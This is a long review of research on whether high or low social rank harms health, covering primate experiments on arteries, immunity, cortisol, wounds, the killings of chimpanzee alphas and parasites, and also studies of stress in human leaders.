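The two reviews disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Petticrew and Davey Smith counted studies and found them inconsistent, partly because they grouped experiments on stable groups with experiments on unstable ones. For instance, Hamm, Kaplan and colleagues (1983), in *Effects of gender and social behavior*, studied stable groups and found worse disease in submissive monkeys of both sexes. This seems to contradict the findings in males from 1982 and 1987, but the male results fit together fairly well once stability is taken into account. The objection that almost everything depends on one laboratory remains.

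A recent experiment at Wake Forest University weakens the evidence on females. Abusheikha, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Differential effects of Mediterranean vs. Western diets on coronary atherosclerosis*, fed 38 females one of two diets for 30 months. As expected, subordinates were groomed less, received more aggression and had higher blood pressure, but their coronary arteries were no worse. In one of the three arteries, dominants had more thickening than subordinates, averaging 0.028 square millimetres against 0.019, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Abusheikha and colleagues still conclude that subordination harms the arteries, based on a difference in gene activity, mostly in the carotid arteries of the neck. None of the monkeys had much disease, so an effect of rank might not have had time to appear.

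Captivity limits the conclusions further. Diet is the less serious problem, because reshuffling increased disease in the 1983 experiment even though the males ate little fat. Reshuffling is harder to defend as a model of life in the wild, because a new set of rivals every month is far more upheaval than a male baboon faces in the Masai Mara, where an alpha holds his rank for about a year, and a caged male cannot leave. Sapolsky has also pointed out that many primates die on the way to laboratories, so the survivors may be unusually tough or permanently weakened. The experiments show that repeatedly having to win high rank can damage a male's arteries, but they cannot show how often this happens in the wild.

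### Assigning rank by order of arrival

The clearest test of whether rank itself affects health comes from rhesus macaques. In the wild, a female usually inherits her rank from her mother. But when researchers form a group by introducing unrelated females one at a time, those that arrive earlier generally outrank those that arrive later, so the researchers can largely decide in advance who will be dominant. A team that included the biologist Jenny Tung used this method in a 2012 study of gene activity in immune cells, and a larger experiment followed in 2016.

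The 2016 experiment involved 45 adult females at the Yerkes National Primate Research Center in Georgia. The researchers took blood from each female and exposed some of it to a compound that mimics a bacterial infection. According to Scientific American's *Who's Top Monkey?*, thousands of genes differed in activity between high- and low-ranking females. Genes linked to natural killer cells, which help contain viruses, were more active in high-ranking females. Blood from low-ranking females had a much stronger inflammatory response to the compound.

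The researchers then put the top-ranking females together in a new group, the second-ranking females in another, and so on, so that many ranks had to change. Henry, in *Low Social Status May Weaken Immune System in Monkeys*, reports that the activity of genes associated with stress and inflammation changed along with status. Inborn differences between the females cannot explain this result, because the same females were measured at different ranks. Nor can food or medical care, which were the same for all of them.

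Low rank therefore changes the immune system, at least in captive females. Some of the effect probably comes from a lack of social support, since Emory Medicine Magazine's *Social Climbers* reports that better support could also reverse it. Strong inflammation helps fight bacteria but damages tissue if it lasts too long. The experiment measured gene activity over months rather than illness or lifespan, so it is not known how much harm these females would have suffered.

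Among wild male baboons in Amboseli, by contrast, inflammation genes are more active in high-ranking males, though rank does not seem to be the cause. The difference between these baboons and the captive macaques could be due to sex, species or how the animals win rank. None of these experiments assigned ranks to males. Order of arrival might not determine a male's rank, because it depends far more on fighting than a female's does.

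### Isolation and hair cortisol

Studies of cortisol in captive rhesus macaques have had mixed results. *Social correlates of the dominance rank and long-term cortisol levels* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2016) measured long-term cortisol in hair. Among 11 adult males in two groups, cortisol was higher in subordinates and in males that received more severe aggression. Among 13 adolescents, whose hierarchies were less strict, cortisol did not differ by rank. Feng and colleagues concluded that strict hierarchies make low rank stressful. But their earlier work on females found the opposite, with higher cortisol in subordinates only where the hierarchy was less strict. Adult male rhesus macaques also do not live in all-male groups in the wild, and confinement without females may have made these hierarchies unusually harsh.

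Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Social status predicts physiological and behavioral responses to chronic stress*, compared how high- and low-ranking females coped with the same hardship. They moved all 13 females from two established groups into single cages for four weeks, where the monkeys could hear and smell but not see or touch one another. Once a day the researchers either restricted a monkey's space or intimidated her. They then put the groups back together for another four weeks.

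Rank was unrelated to hair cortisol before the isolation. Afterwards, cortisol had risen clearly in the high-ranking females but not in the low-ranking ones. The high-ranking females' cortisol fell again once they were back with their companions. The only change in rank was that two low-ranking females swapped places. Low-ranking females became less aggressive towards each other and groomed each other more.

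Zhang and colleagues conclude that high-ranking animals are more susceptible to chronic stress, but these animals may instead have had more to lose. High-ranking females received the most grooming before the isolation and lost it when they were caged alone. Low-ranking females lost less grooming and escaped their superiors for a month, which may have offset some of the hardship. This explanation fits an earlier experiment in Petticrew and Davey Smith's review, in which female cynomolgus macaques that lived alone had more artery disease than dominant females in groups, but not more than subordinates.

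Isolation also freed the high-ranking females from having to defend their rank. If defending it had been a heavy burden, a month without rivals should have brought some relief, yet their cortisol rose. The daily intimidation and cramped cages could have outweighed that relief, and Zhang and colleagues had no group that was isolated without those stressors. Still, the result is no evidence that high rank strained females in a settled group. A similar experiment could test whether males that had to fight for their rank would react in the same way.

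## Wounds and killings among high-ranking males

Wounds are more likely than artery disease to limit competition, if high-ranking males are wounded often enough. A wound hurts immediately, can leave an animal lame for weeks, and is visible to rivals. A macaque cannot feel its arteries narrowing, so this damage does not change how it competes.

### How often males are wounded

*Contexts and patterns of injuries in free-ranging male baboons (Papio Cynocephalus)* reports that fewer than 1 per cent of aggressive contests between male baboons led to an injury, yet fights with other males injured each male about once every six weeks. At those rates, a male must have had more than 100 contests in six weeks, or at least two a day. Most of the wounds were slashes from canine teeth, and sometimes the winner was the one injured.

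Injury rates are hard to compare across studies, so comparing ranks within one study is more informative. Archie, Altmann and Alberts (2012) used 27 years of records from Amboseli, which contain 633 injuries and illnesses in adult males over roughly 790 male-years of observation. That is about 0.8 cases per male per year, compared with about eight injuries a year in the study above. The real difference is probably smaller, because observers at Amboseli watched from a few metres away and the researchers think they missed many mild injuries.

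MacCormick, MacNulty and colleagues (2012), in *Male and female aggression*, analysed 20 years of records on wild olive baboons at Gombe in Tanzania. Males had significantly more wounds than females, and both sexes had the most at the ages when they competed hardest for rank. Among males who had joined from other groups, those of higher rank were more likely to be wounded. Males of the same age who still lived in their birth group had fewer wounds, so competition seems to matter more than age. Among females, who inherit their rank, rank made no difference to the risk of being wounded.

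In Amboseli, injuries were most common among middle-ranking, middle-aged males, according to the Daily Herald's *Baboons show life at the top can be good for your health*, possibly because the middle ranks include males both rising and falling in the hierarchy. Findings from the two sites differ on whether top-ranking males are hurt most often. Alphas' wounds in Amboseli were no milder than other males'. They averaged 4.8 centimetres, compared with about 3.8 in lower-ranking males, a difference that could be due to chance.

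Male chimpanzees also have more injuries than females at every stage of life except infancy. *Sex differences in health burdens across the lifespan in wild chimpanzees* found that the likelihood of injury rises until the mid-30s. That is later than most alpha males reach the top, at least at Mahale in Tanzania, where three recent alphas all held the position between the ages of about 19 and 25. Injuries also come from hunting and patrolling the border, so they don't reflect competition for rank alone.

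### Rhesus macaques on Cayo Santiago

The best evidence on whether wounds kill comes from the rhesus macaques of Cayo Santiago, an island off Puerto Rico. The island has no predators, and staff feed the monkeys but do not treat their injuries. Pavez-Fox, Kimock and colleagues (2022), in *Reduced injury risk links sociality to survival in a group-living primate*, studied 1,041 injuries recorded over ten years. An injured animal was nearly three times as likely as an uninjured one to die within the next two months. In males, the extra risk came from severe injuries, such as broken bones or wounds to the head, belly or genitals. Males had 251 of these and females 147.

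Male rhesus macaques gain rank mainly by queuing, so those that have been in a group longest usually rank highest. Pavez-Fox and colleagues therefore used time in the group as a stand-in for rank. Among young males, those with low status had more injuries. The pattern seemed to reverse among older males, but the researchers treat this as no real difference. The few young males with high status had not yet left their birth group, and their mothers' families may have protected them. For males of any status, the odds of injury were more than three times as high in the mating season as outside it.

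Much of the danger seems to come from outside the group. In *Socioecological drivers of injuries in female and male rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta)* (2024), Pavez-Fox, Siracusa and colleagues found that males in larger groups had fewer injuries, although the number of males in a group did not affect how often they attacked one another. For every 59 extra adults, a male's odds of injury fell by about 20 per cent. (The paper gives 44 per cent, but its log-odds coefficient of −0.22 converts to 20.) The likeliest source of wounds is therefore fighting between groups or with males trying to join. High rank need not be especially dangerous where males queue for it, but it appears to be more dangerous among baboons, whose males have to fight for it.

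### Why high-ranking baboons heal faster

Among 144 males in Amboseli, high-ranking males took an average of about 25 days to recover from an injury or illness, and low-ranking males took about 31. Archie and colleagues analysed 448 cases, nearly all of them injuries. At any given time, males at the top of the hierarchy that had not yet healed were about 2.7 times as likely to heal as those at the bottom (the hazard ratio), after adjusting for age and group size. Older males healed more slowly, but most of that difference disappeared after adjusting for rank.

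After 1991, observers updated each record only every two weeks on average, so individual healing times are approximate. But they checked males of all ranks about equally often, so the gaps between updates should not have made high-ranking males look healthier.

The Amboseli Baboon Research Project's *Social status predicts wound healing in males* reports that alphas healed faster than all other males, even others of high rank. High-ranking males were also less likely to fall ill. Alphas' high testosterone and glucocorticoids and their apparent shortage of energy should slow healing, so these findings count against the idea that high rank simply suppresses immunity.

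The timing of the hormones may explain this. Michaela Hau, a physiologist quoted by the Daily Herald, suggests that an alpha's high average hormone level could come from many short spikes instead of constant stress. Short spikes can speed up healing, whereas a long rise tends to slow it. The two patterns are hard to distinguish using faecal samples.

Rank may instead have no effect on healing, and males who heal quickly may be the ones who become alpha. Researchers could test this by comparing the same male's healing before and after he lost rank, though he would also be older by then. In either case, fast healing means that wounds limit alphas less, because an injured alpha spends less time in poor condition while rivals are watching him.

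On Cayo Santiago, rank did not affect whether an injured monkey survived. Daily feeding may have removed an advantage that high-ranking animals have in the wild.

### The killing of Pimu

A wound can be far more dangerous when other males take advantage of it. *Death of the Alpha* (Kaburu, Inoue and Newton-Fisher, 2013) describes the first known case of chimpanzees killing the reigning alpha of their own community. The alpha, 23-year-old Pimu, had led the M-group at Mahale since displacing Alofu in 2007. A tourist guide and two trackers saw him die on 2 October 2011. The researchers interviewed them separately within a week and watched a video of part of the attack.

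There was little warning. In the two months before, the hierarchy scored 0.04 on an index that typically runs from 0 (stable) to 0.5 (unstable). Three weeks earlier, though, the beta male, Primus, and another male had chased Pimu up a tree while he was harassing a female. Pimu also directed more aggression at Primus than at any other male.

On the morning of the killing, Pimu charged at Primus twice. Both times Primus gave submissive pant-grunts and ran away. Half an hour later the two were grooming when Pimu bit Primus on the hand. Primus bit back, and they fought for at least 35 seconds. A female bit Pimu during the fight, which gave Primus the chance to bite him on the back. Both males had deep cuts by the time Primus broke away and ran screaming towards the other males.

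Four of those males then attacked Pimu: Alofu, who ranked third, and the males ranked fifth, sixth and ninth. Primus left. Two other males threatened the attackers, but Alofu pushed them aside. About two hours into the attack, Alofu displayed for 15 minutes while Pimu lay bleeding. Pimu then pant-grunted to him, but the four attacked again. Kalunde, a former alpha aged about 48, hit Pimu on the head with a large stone, and by 13:25 Pimu was dead. The only reported wound among the four attackers was a cut on Alofu's knee.

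Alofu took over as alpha. Ranks became less stable over the next month, with the index rising to 0.14, but Alofu kept his position when Primus returned after almost a week. The beta male had fought the alpha and gained nothing, while the third-ranked male had left the dangerous fighting to him.

Kaburu and colleagues think Alofu took an unexpected opportunity, since nothing suggested he had been about to challenge Pimu. If they are right, an alpha can be in danger even when the hierarchy is stable. Researchers in the hormone studies at Kanyawara and Taï judged stability by changes in rank, and by that standard Pimu's last weeks would have looked stable.

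### The killing of Foudouko

A male can remain in danger after losing the top position. Foudouko was alpha at Fongoli in Senegal from early 2005, when he was probably in his late teens, until September 2007. In *Intragroup Lethal Aggression in West African Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes verus)*, Pruetz, Boyer Ontl and colleagues (2017) report that he then spent more than five years on the edge of the community, including almost nine months in 2008 when nobody saw him.

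Observers recorded him on only three days between December 2008 and May 2012, but on about a dozen over the following year, as he tried to rejoin the group. In June 2012 five males apparently chased him, but in February 2013 he pant-grunted to another male, who groomed him, and he mated with a female shortly afterwards. In April he groomed members of a large party and seemed reluctant to leave a fertile female.

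On 15 June 2013 observers found the community's males gathered around Foudouko's body. Nobody had seen the attack, so the killers are unknown. But Foudouko had gashes on his arm, thigh and ribs, and one of the other males had several small fresh wounds. Over the next few hours, members of the community hit and dragged the body. A young adult male and an older female attacked it most often, and the female ate some of the flesh.

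Greshko (2017), in *In Rare Killing, Chimpanzees Cannibalize Former Leader*, reports that researchers suggested competition for mates led to the killing. Fongoli had about three adult males for every two females, and one female was at her most fertile that morning. The males may also have feared that Foudouko would try to regain his rank. He had not been alpha for nearly six years, so his death did not open up the alpha position, and any gain to the killers would have come from having one fewer rival.

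### Coalitions against the top male

Pimu was probably a match for any single male in his community, but he could not fight off four. Males who attack in a group run little risk, so an alpha's safety depends on what other males do. An alpha's friends may not protect him. Three of Pimu's four attackers were the males he groomed and spent time with most. They included Kalunde, whose main supporter against other males had been Pimu.

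Kaburu and colleagues suggest that males have less reason to spare a rival when neighbouring communities pose little threat, as may have been true at Mahale. The attackers also had more to gain from Pimu's death than his two defenders had from saving him, because a defender risked being attacked next.

Such killings are rare. Pruetz and colleagues cite nine killings of weaned chimpanzees by members of their own communities in 426 years of observation. Even if every victim had been a reigning alpha, the chance of being killed this way during a four-year tenure like Pimu's would have been less than 9 per cent. The true risk is much lower because most of the known victims were not reigning alphas.

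Three of the six adult male victims in the two papers were former alphas, and the others were the alpha Pimu and two low-ranking young adults. But four of the ten adult males at Mahale in 2011 were current or former alphas, so two or three such victims out of six would be expected by chance. Males also usually survive losing the top position. The three former alphas at Mahale were still living in the community and ranked third, fourth and sixth.

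The attack on Pimu depended on his chance fight with Primus. In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, Wrangham (2021) argues that chimpanzees lack the language they would need to plan the killing of a despot. Humans can choose a moment when the victim has no allies nearby, which makes the attack easy and safe for the killers. Wrangham builds on Christopher Boehm's proposal that early human coalitions regularly killed domineering males, which selected against aggression over many generations. If so, the danger of high rank has led to inherited limits on how people pursue it. But nobody knows how often such killings happened in prehistory, so the proposal is hard to test.

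### How threats replace fights

Most disputes end with one animal giving way, unhurt. On his last morning, Pimu charged Primus twice, and Primus gave way both times without a scratch. Even a brief clash can raise a chimpanzee's cortisol, but threats are much safer than biting. On Cayo Santiago, only 522 of 18,880 recorded aggressive events, under 3 per cent, involved physical contact such as a bite or a blow. About half of the aggression among olive baboons includes chasing, which gives the victim a chance to escape, according to *Wound healing in wild male baboons*. Most of the wounds in that study were mild, and they had little effect on survival.

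Male white-faced capuchins sometimes kill one another in contests for alpha rank, but *Dominance rank, facial morphology and testes size in male white-faced capuchins* reports that aggression between males in a group is rare once the hierarchy has settled. Alphas hold their position for anywhere from a few weeks to 18 years, and father about 80 to 100 per cent of the young born during that time. They also had wider faces relative to face height than subordinates, even after controlling for body length. A wide face may deter rivals from starting a fight, but the study did not test whether it does.

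A low injury rate is weak evidence that injuries do not limit competition, because males may back down when a fight would be dangerous. The clearest sign of this in these records is that wounds become more common when males have more to gain or are less sure who will win, as in the mating season or after joining a new group.

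## Comparisons across primate species: when high rank costs more than low rank

Even closely related animals differ in whether high or low rank is harder on the body. High-ranking male chimpanzees at Kanyawara have more cortisol than low-ranking ones, while dominant olive baboons in stable troops have less than their subordinates. Several teams have compared species to explain this difference, and they mainly point to the effort that rank takes and the sex of the animal, which are closely connected.

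### Cortisol in seven species

In 2003 Abbott and others compared the cortisol of subordinates and dominants in seven primate species, keeping the sexes separate. Petticrew and Davey Smith list the ten results, which give subordinates' cortisol as a percentage of dominants':

| Species | Females | Males |
|---|---|---|
| Common marmoset | 45 | |
| Cotton-top tamarin | 80 | 82 |
| Squirrel monkey | 98 | 145 |
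| Rhesus macaque | | 99 |
| Talapoin monkey | 105 | 154 |
| Cynomolgus macaque | 127 | |
| Olive baboon | | 147 |

Abbott and others concluded that low rank has no consistent effect on cortisol across primates. They found that subordinates had high cortisol relative to dominants in species where dominants often harassed them and where they had little support from relatives or other companions.

Marmosets fit this explanation well. Usually only one female in a group breeds, and her grown daughters stay as helpers, so a subordinate lives among close relatives. *Hair Steroid Signatures of Cooperative Breeding in Male and Female Common Marmosets* (2026) reports that breeding females had more cortisol in their hair than any other category of marmoset, even though the researchers left out pregnant females. Still, ten ratios are very few for identifying two separate causes. Marmosets and tamarins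 are also close relatives with similar family lives, so they hardly count as independent cases.

In the table, subordinate males averaged about 125 per cent of dominants' cortisol levels and subordinate females about 91 per cent, so low rank looks worse for males. But later surveys of wild primates found the opposite.

Captivity may explain some of this, since most of the animals in the 2003 comparison were captive and a caged subordinate cannot get away from a dominant. In wolves, dominants have higher stress hormones in the wild, but subordinates are more stressed in captivity. Research on other animals has the same problem. Killen and colleagues note that biologists have mostly studied social stress in dominant and subordinate pairs, and that its effects are generally more extreme for the subordinate. In some species, a subordinate's metabolic rate rises with the aggression it receives.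 But studies of pairs may exaggerate these effects, because being shut in with a single stronger rival is about the worst position for a subordinate.

### Scoring the effort of high rank

Goymann and Wingfield (2004) proposed that stress hormones (glucocorticoids) should be higher in animals of whichever rank carries the greater allostatic load, the wear from constantly adjusting to demands. For each species, they scored the load on dominants, including the effort of gaining and keeping rank, and the load on subordinates. The relative load of the two ranks predicted their relative glucocorticoid levels.

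Male chimpanzees at Kanyawara can show how such a prediction works. The scores here are invented, and run from 0 (no strain) to 3 (heavy strain):

| Source of strain | High-ranking male | Low-ranking male |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting to gain rank | 3 | 1 |
| Displaying to keep it | 3 | 1 |
| Being chased or attacked | 1 | 3 |
| Losing feeding time | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 7 |

The ratio is 9/7, or about 1.3. Because it is above 1, high-ranking males should have more stress hormones than low-ranking males, and they do. A high-ranking female macaque who inherited her rank might score 1 for keeping it and 0 for everything else. A low-ranking female might score 0 for gaining and keeping rank and 2 on each of the other two measures. The ratio is then 1/4, so the low-ranking female should have more stress hormones.

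Small changes in scoring can also change the prediction in the chimpanzee example. If a scorer gave the low-ranking male one more point for fighting and one more for lost feeding time, the totals would be equal and the method would predict no difference. Researchers who already know which rank has more cortisol may tend to give scores that match that result.

Habig, Doellman and colleagues (2018), in *Social status and parasitism in male and female vertebrates*, used the scoring to study parasite burden. They asked the researchers behind each study to score their own animals. If nobody replied, four members of the team scored the species independently and used the median. Relative load had almost no correlation with relative parasite burden in males (−0.01 across 50 analyses) or females (−0.04 across 48). This weakens the case that the load of high rank wears down an animal's defences, though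 it does not directly contradict the hormone result. Habig and colleagues suggest that the scores may be too crude.

### Why the sexes differ

Two later surveys, Cavigelli and Caruso (2015) and Beehner and Bergman (2017), focused on hormones in primates. The second covered more than 60 studies of wild primates. Muller and colleagues summarise the surveys as showing that many studies found no effect of rank, but those that did usually found higher glucocorticoids in dominant than in subordinate males, and lower levels in dominant than in subordinate females.

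The usual explanation is that males often gain more offspring from high rank than females do, so they have more reason to take great risks for it. A male who keeps rivals away from several fertile females can father many young in a short time, while pregnancy and nursing limit how many a female can have. Even so, Shivani and colleagues, in *Dominance rank and female reproductive success*, pooled 444 results from 86 mammal species and found that high-ranking females generally reproduce more successfully than low-ranking ones.

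The sexes also gain rank differently. Males in many species have to fight for it, and the muscle and large canines they need take energy to maintain even between fights. Female baboons and macaques usually inherit their rank, so a dominant female doesn't have to win a series of dangerous fights to eat well and suffer little harassment, while subordinate females are harassed more and eat worse. The experiments that assigned ranks to female macaques support this part of the explanation, since low rank itself changed the animals' immune cells.

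In the Kanyawara chimpanzee community, dominant males have higher glucocorticoid levels than subordinate males, but a six-year study found lower levels in dominant females than in subordinate females. The difference between females was greatest during nursing, when they need the most energy. It seems to depend mostly on access to food, whereas aggression accounts for much of the difference between males.

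If the explanation is right, sex should matter less in species where dominant females also compete hard to breed. Cooperative breeders, in which helpers raise the young of one or a few dominant animals, are a good test. Breeding female marmosets have high cortisol, as the explanation predicts. In African wild dogs and grey wolves, dominants of both sexes have higher glucocorticoid levels than subordinates. However, dominant wolves were no more aggressive than subordinates, and dominant wild dogs were more aggressive only in the mating season, although their glucocorticoids stayed high all year. Something other than fighting must be raising these hormones, perhaps other demands of breeding.

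Few studies have tested Cavigelli and Caruso's hypothesis that dominants have brief hormone peaks while subordinates have lasting strain. Limited evidence from female ring-tailed lemurs supports it. They breed for only one to three weeks a year, so a dominant female has many quiet months in which her hormones can return to a low level. Male chimpanzees may encounter a fertile female in any month, which could be why the hypothesis failed at Kanyawara.

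These differences matter only if high glucocorticoid levels are harmful. Muller and colleagues cite four field studies of primates in which animals with high levels survived less well. The studies followed the female baboons in Amboseli, ring-tailed lemurs, grey mouse lemurs and vervet monkeys. Vervets with high levels in ordinary times were more likely to die in a later drought. The studies compared hormone levels, not ranks, so they don't establish that high rank shortens life. Across vertebrates, though, dominant females routinely outlive subordinates, while dominant males have no consistent advantage in lifespan despite their better access to food.

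### Parasites

Researchers can also compare parasite levels between ranks, which does not depend on hormone measurements. Habig and colleagues pooled 66 analyses of males and 62 of females, in animals from fish to primates. They expressed each result as d, the difference in parasite levels between dominants and subordinates, in standard deviations. A positive d means that dominants had more parasites.

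| Animals | Analyses | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All males | 66 | 0.51 | 0.13 to 0.97 |
| All females | 62 | 0.32 | −0.06 to 0.74 |
| Male primates | 24 | 0.83 | 0.04 to 1.85 |
| Female primates | 36 | 0.39 | −0.11 to 0.95 |

If parasite burdens followed a bell curve, an effect size (d) of 0.51 would mean that a randomly chosen dominant male had more parasites than a randomly chosen subordinate about 64 per cent of the time. Among male primates, the figure would be 72 per cent. This is a real disadvantage, but many dominant males would still have fewer parasites than their subordinates.

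These results are weak evidence of a sex difference, although Muller and colleagues cite them as another sign that high rank is harder on males. The effect is statistically clear in males and not quite clear in females, but the two estimates differ by only 0.19, with a margin of error of about 0.6 either way. The females' result also leans towards more parasites in dominants, the reverse of the usual pattern in their hormones.

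That mismatch suggests that many of the parasites have little to do with stress. Dominant animals may pick up more parasites because they eat and mate more. Dominant reindeer eat more vegetation and have more worms, and dominant male cats mate more and are more often infected with feline immunodeficiency virus. These parasites come with the extra food and mating that rank brings, so a dominant animal would have them even if it never had to fight.

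Another possibility is that dominant males put energy into mating at the expense of immunity. Habig and Archie (2015), in *Social status, immune response and parasitism in males*, pooled 297 analyses and found that most immune responses were about the same in dominants and subordinates. But subordinates made more antibodies, which help fight worms, so dominants might be more vulnerable to worms without having weak immune systems in general.

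Habig and colleagues tried to separate the effects of exposure from those of weakened immunity by comparing parasites that spread in different ways. Animals pick up some parasites from food or from each other, while flying insects carry others to dominants and subordinates alike. Dominant males had more of the first kind (d = 0.70), as expected if exposure matters. For insect-borne parasites, the estimate was close to zero, but it came from only six analyses and its interval ran from −4.2 to 3.9, so the effect could be large in either direction. A better method is to measure exposure directly. Ezenwa did this for Grant's gazelles by counting parasites in the places where territorial males and other males lived, as well as in the animals themselves.

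### What the surveys can hide

In the analysis of males, about 99 per cent of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies instead of sampling error, so the average d of 0.51 is a poor predictor of the effect in any one species. The six analyses of males in egalitarian hierarchies all came from a single study of one species. We cannot infer from them how egalitarian hierarchies affect parasite burdens in general.

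Surveys can also miss effects that depend on exact rank, such as the alpha's high glucocorticoids in Amboseli. If a study pools the top half of a hierarchy and finds that dominants are less stressed, it will count in a survey as evidence that high rank is not stressful, even if the alpha's glucocorticoids are high.

Differences in laboratory tests between studies matter less when a survey compares dominants and subordinates within each study, because both were tested the same way. They still matter if a test affects the results differently by rank, as correcting urine samples for creatinine can.

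Unpublished results may matter more, because researchers are more likely to publish a clear difference than a weak one. Some papers in the parasite survey also gave numbers only for their significant results, so Habig and colleagues contacted the researchers to fill these gaps. They still found signs of publication bias in the studies of males, but their correction suggested that only one analysis was missing. The sex difference in the hormone results is somewhat harder to explain by publication bias. A general preference for clear results would favour effects in either direction, so it would not by itself make dominant males look worse off and dominant females better off. Publication bias could produce that pattern if researchers came to expect it and favoured results that fit.

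A newer meta-analysis, *Social instability is associated with an elevated stress response*, covers 59 articles on birds and mammals. It examines the effects of instability, so it does not establish whether dominants or subordinates are under more strain. The comparison by sex still relies mainly on the 2015 and 2017 surveys.

### Guarding mates and losing weight

The effort of competing for females may explain the hormonal strain of high rank in males, but it does not always lower their energy status. When male long-tailed macaques in Indonesia guarded females, they spent less time feeding, yet their C-peptide, the marker of energy status, did not fall. Girard-Buttoz and colleagues found that guarding males also climbed less, so they probably made up for the lost feeding time by using less energy.

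*Costs of mate-guarding in wild male long-tailed macaques* (2014), a companion paper on the same animals, found that guarding still raised males' stress hormones (glucocorticoids). Guarding was also associated with more aggression between males and more time on the lookout. Alphas had higher glucocorticoid levels than other males even outside the mating period. The researchers think the hormones helped guarding males draw on stored fuel and keep their energy in balance. The threat from rivals could also have raised hormone levels.

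Alphas guard less than their rank would allow, even when only one female is fertile at a time. In one of the three groups, the beta guarded females for 54 per cent of the time observers watched him, compared with 40 per cent for the alpha, and once did so for 33 days in a row. Ignorance doesn't explain the alphas' behaviour, because males can tell when a female is fertile, and the C-peptide results make a lack of energy unlikely. The researchers suggest that hormonal strain and the risk of aggression may limit how much an alpha guards. If so, both reduce what he gains from his rank while he still holds it. But females may also avoid him or prefer other males, which the study did not rule out.

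Rhesus macaques, which have a strict mating season, seem to run short of energy. In an earlier study cited by Girard-Buttoz and colleagues, males' C-peptide fell during the mating season, and fell further in high-ranking males. Milich, Georgiev and colleagues studied the three top males in each of nine groups on Cayo Santiago during the mating season. Glucocorticoids were higher in alphas and when more females were conceiving. Males in this population mostly queue for rank, so alphas can apparently be under extra strain even when they did not have to fight for their position.

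Girard-Buttoz and colleagues propose that mate guarding drains males' energy most in species with a strict breeding season, because males of other species have evolved to keep their energy steady all year. This idea is hard to reconcile with evidence from baboons and chimpanzees. Both breed throughout the year, yet alpha baboons in Amboseli and high-ranking chimpanzees at Kanyawara show signs of having less energy than other males. How far a male must travel to keep up with a female, and whether he can feed on the way, may matter as much as whether breeding is seasonal.

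Body weight measures lost energy more directly. In *Balancing Reproduction and Survival*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) weighed black-and-white snub-nosed monkeys in the mountains of south-west China by putting food on an electronic scale. These monkeys live in units of one adult male and several females, within a larger band. The males' average weight fell from 23.2 to 20.6 kilograms over the mating season, from June to September, a loss of 11.1 per cent. They lost less over the long, cold winter, 7.4 per cent.

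Males with more females lost more weight, which suggests that the effort of keeping a large unit caused the loss. However, this comparison appears, from the published statistics, to include only seven males. The fitted line also predicts a loss of about half a kilogram for a male with 2.5 females, the average in the band, but the males lost 2.6 kilograms on average. The direction of the effect may be right, but its estimated size is unreliable.

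Females lost 12.9 per cent of their weight over the same months, so the mating season was at least as hard on them. Li and colleagues did not compare the unit leaders with the bachelor males, who live in a separate group, so it is unclear how much of the leaders' weight loss came from high status rather than from the mating season itself. The leaders gained 2.4 kilograms between March and June, almost as much as they lost over the mating season. If the loss limits how long a male can keep his females, rivals should take over units more often in early autumn, when the leaders have just lost weight, than in early summer, when they are heaviest.

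## Human leaders: stress hormones, ageing and lifespan

Unlike a baboon, which has one rank in one troop, a person belongs to several hierarchies at once. Someone who takes orders all day at work may captain a football team in the evening. People can gain rank through dominance, where others give way because they fear them or need something they control, or through prestige, where others defer freely because they value their skill, knowledge or generosity. Most leaders have some of each. A surgeon who heads a department may have her colleagues' respect and also the power to block their promotion.

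Both differences make it harder to tell what high rank does to the body. Prestige ought to take less effort to hold, because people who defer willingly do not need constant reminders. And a researcher who measures a person's place in only one hierarchy may pick one that hardly matters to that person. *The relative importance of family socioeconomic status and school-based peer hierarchies* compared several hierarchies as predictors of pupils' morning cortisol. According to Feng and colleagues' summary, the family's social position made no difference, but boys' cortisol rose steadily with their social standing at school, and among girls only those at the very top had high levels.

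### Leaders and non-leaders at Harvard

For decades many people assumed that leaders were under unusual stress, and a flawed experiment from 1958 seemed to confirm it. Rhesus monkeys that could control whether they received electric shocks developed more ulcers than monkeys that received them passively. Sherman, Lee and colleagues (2012) recount in *Leadership is associated with lower levels of stress* that this result was an artefact, because the experimenters had given control of the shocks (the "executive" role) to the more emotionally reactive animals instead of assigning it at random.

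Sherman and colleagues recruited people from the Boston area and from a Harvard course for public officials, which takes civilians and officers at about the level of colonel. They counted anyone who managed other people as a leader, which gave 148 leaders and 65 non-leaders. Each person gave one saliva sample at about 3.30 pm and filled in an anxiety questionnaire. Leaders' cortisol was 0.54 standard deviations lower on average. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a leader would have less cortisol than a non-leader in about 65 per cent of randomly chosen pairs. Leaders also reported less anxiety. Both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for sex, age, education, income and mood.

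Leaders typically woke at 6.00 and non-leaders at 7.30. Cortisol falls through the day, so the leaders' levels had more time to drop by mid-afternoon. The researchers also adjusted for waking time, and leaders still had lower levels. Leaders slept 37 minutes less, one of the few signs in the data that their jobs were more demanding.

In a second study, which included only leaders, those with more subordinates and more authority had lower cortisol and less anxiety. Sherman and colleagues attribute this to a sense of control, which they measured with statements such as "I can get people to listen to what I say". Their figures support this explanation much better for anxiety than for cortisol. Multiplying the link between rank and control (0.36) by the link between control and anxiety (−0.61) gives −0.22, which is nearly all of the total link between rank and anxiety (−0.23). For cortisol, the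 same calculation gives 0.36 × −0.20 = −0.07, only a fifth of the total (−0.36), so something else must explain most of the difference. Agreeing that other people listen to you is also close to reporting that you have high rank.

Leaders with many subordinates in total felt more in control, but leaders who directly managed many people did not. The researchers suggest that high-ranking leaders delegate day-to-day management.

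These leaders had unusually secure jobs, since an organisation in upheaval is unlikely to send its managers on a course. Those on the course were also away from their offices, so the saliva samples were probably not taken during the hardest hours of the job, just as Sapolsky's blood samples came from baboons at rest. The results therefore provide little evidence about leaders whose positions are under threat.

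### Promotion and health in the British civil service

*Inequalities in Death* (Marmot, Shipley and Rose, 1984) reports on the first Whitehall study, which followed 17,530 British civil servants for ten years. Men in the lowest grade died at about three times the rate of top administrators, and smoking and other known risks explained only part of the gap. A second Whitehall study, which began in the 1980s, linked heart disease to having little control over one's work. Sapolsky gives much the same explanation for stress in low-ranking baboons.

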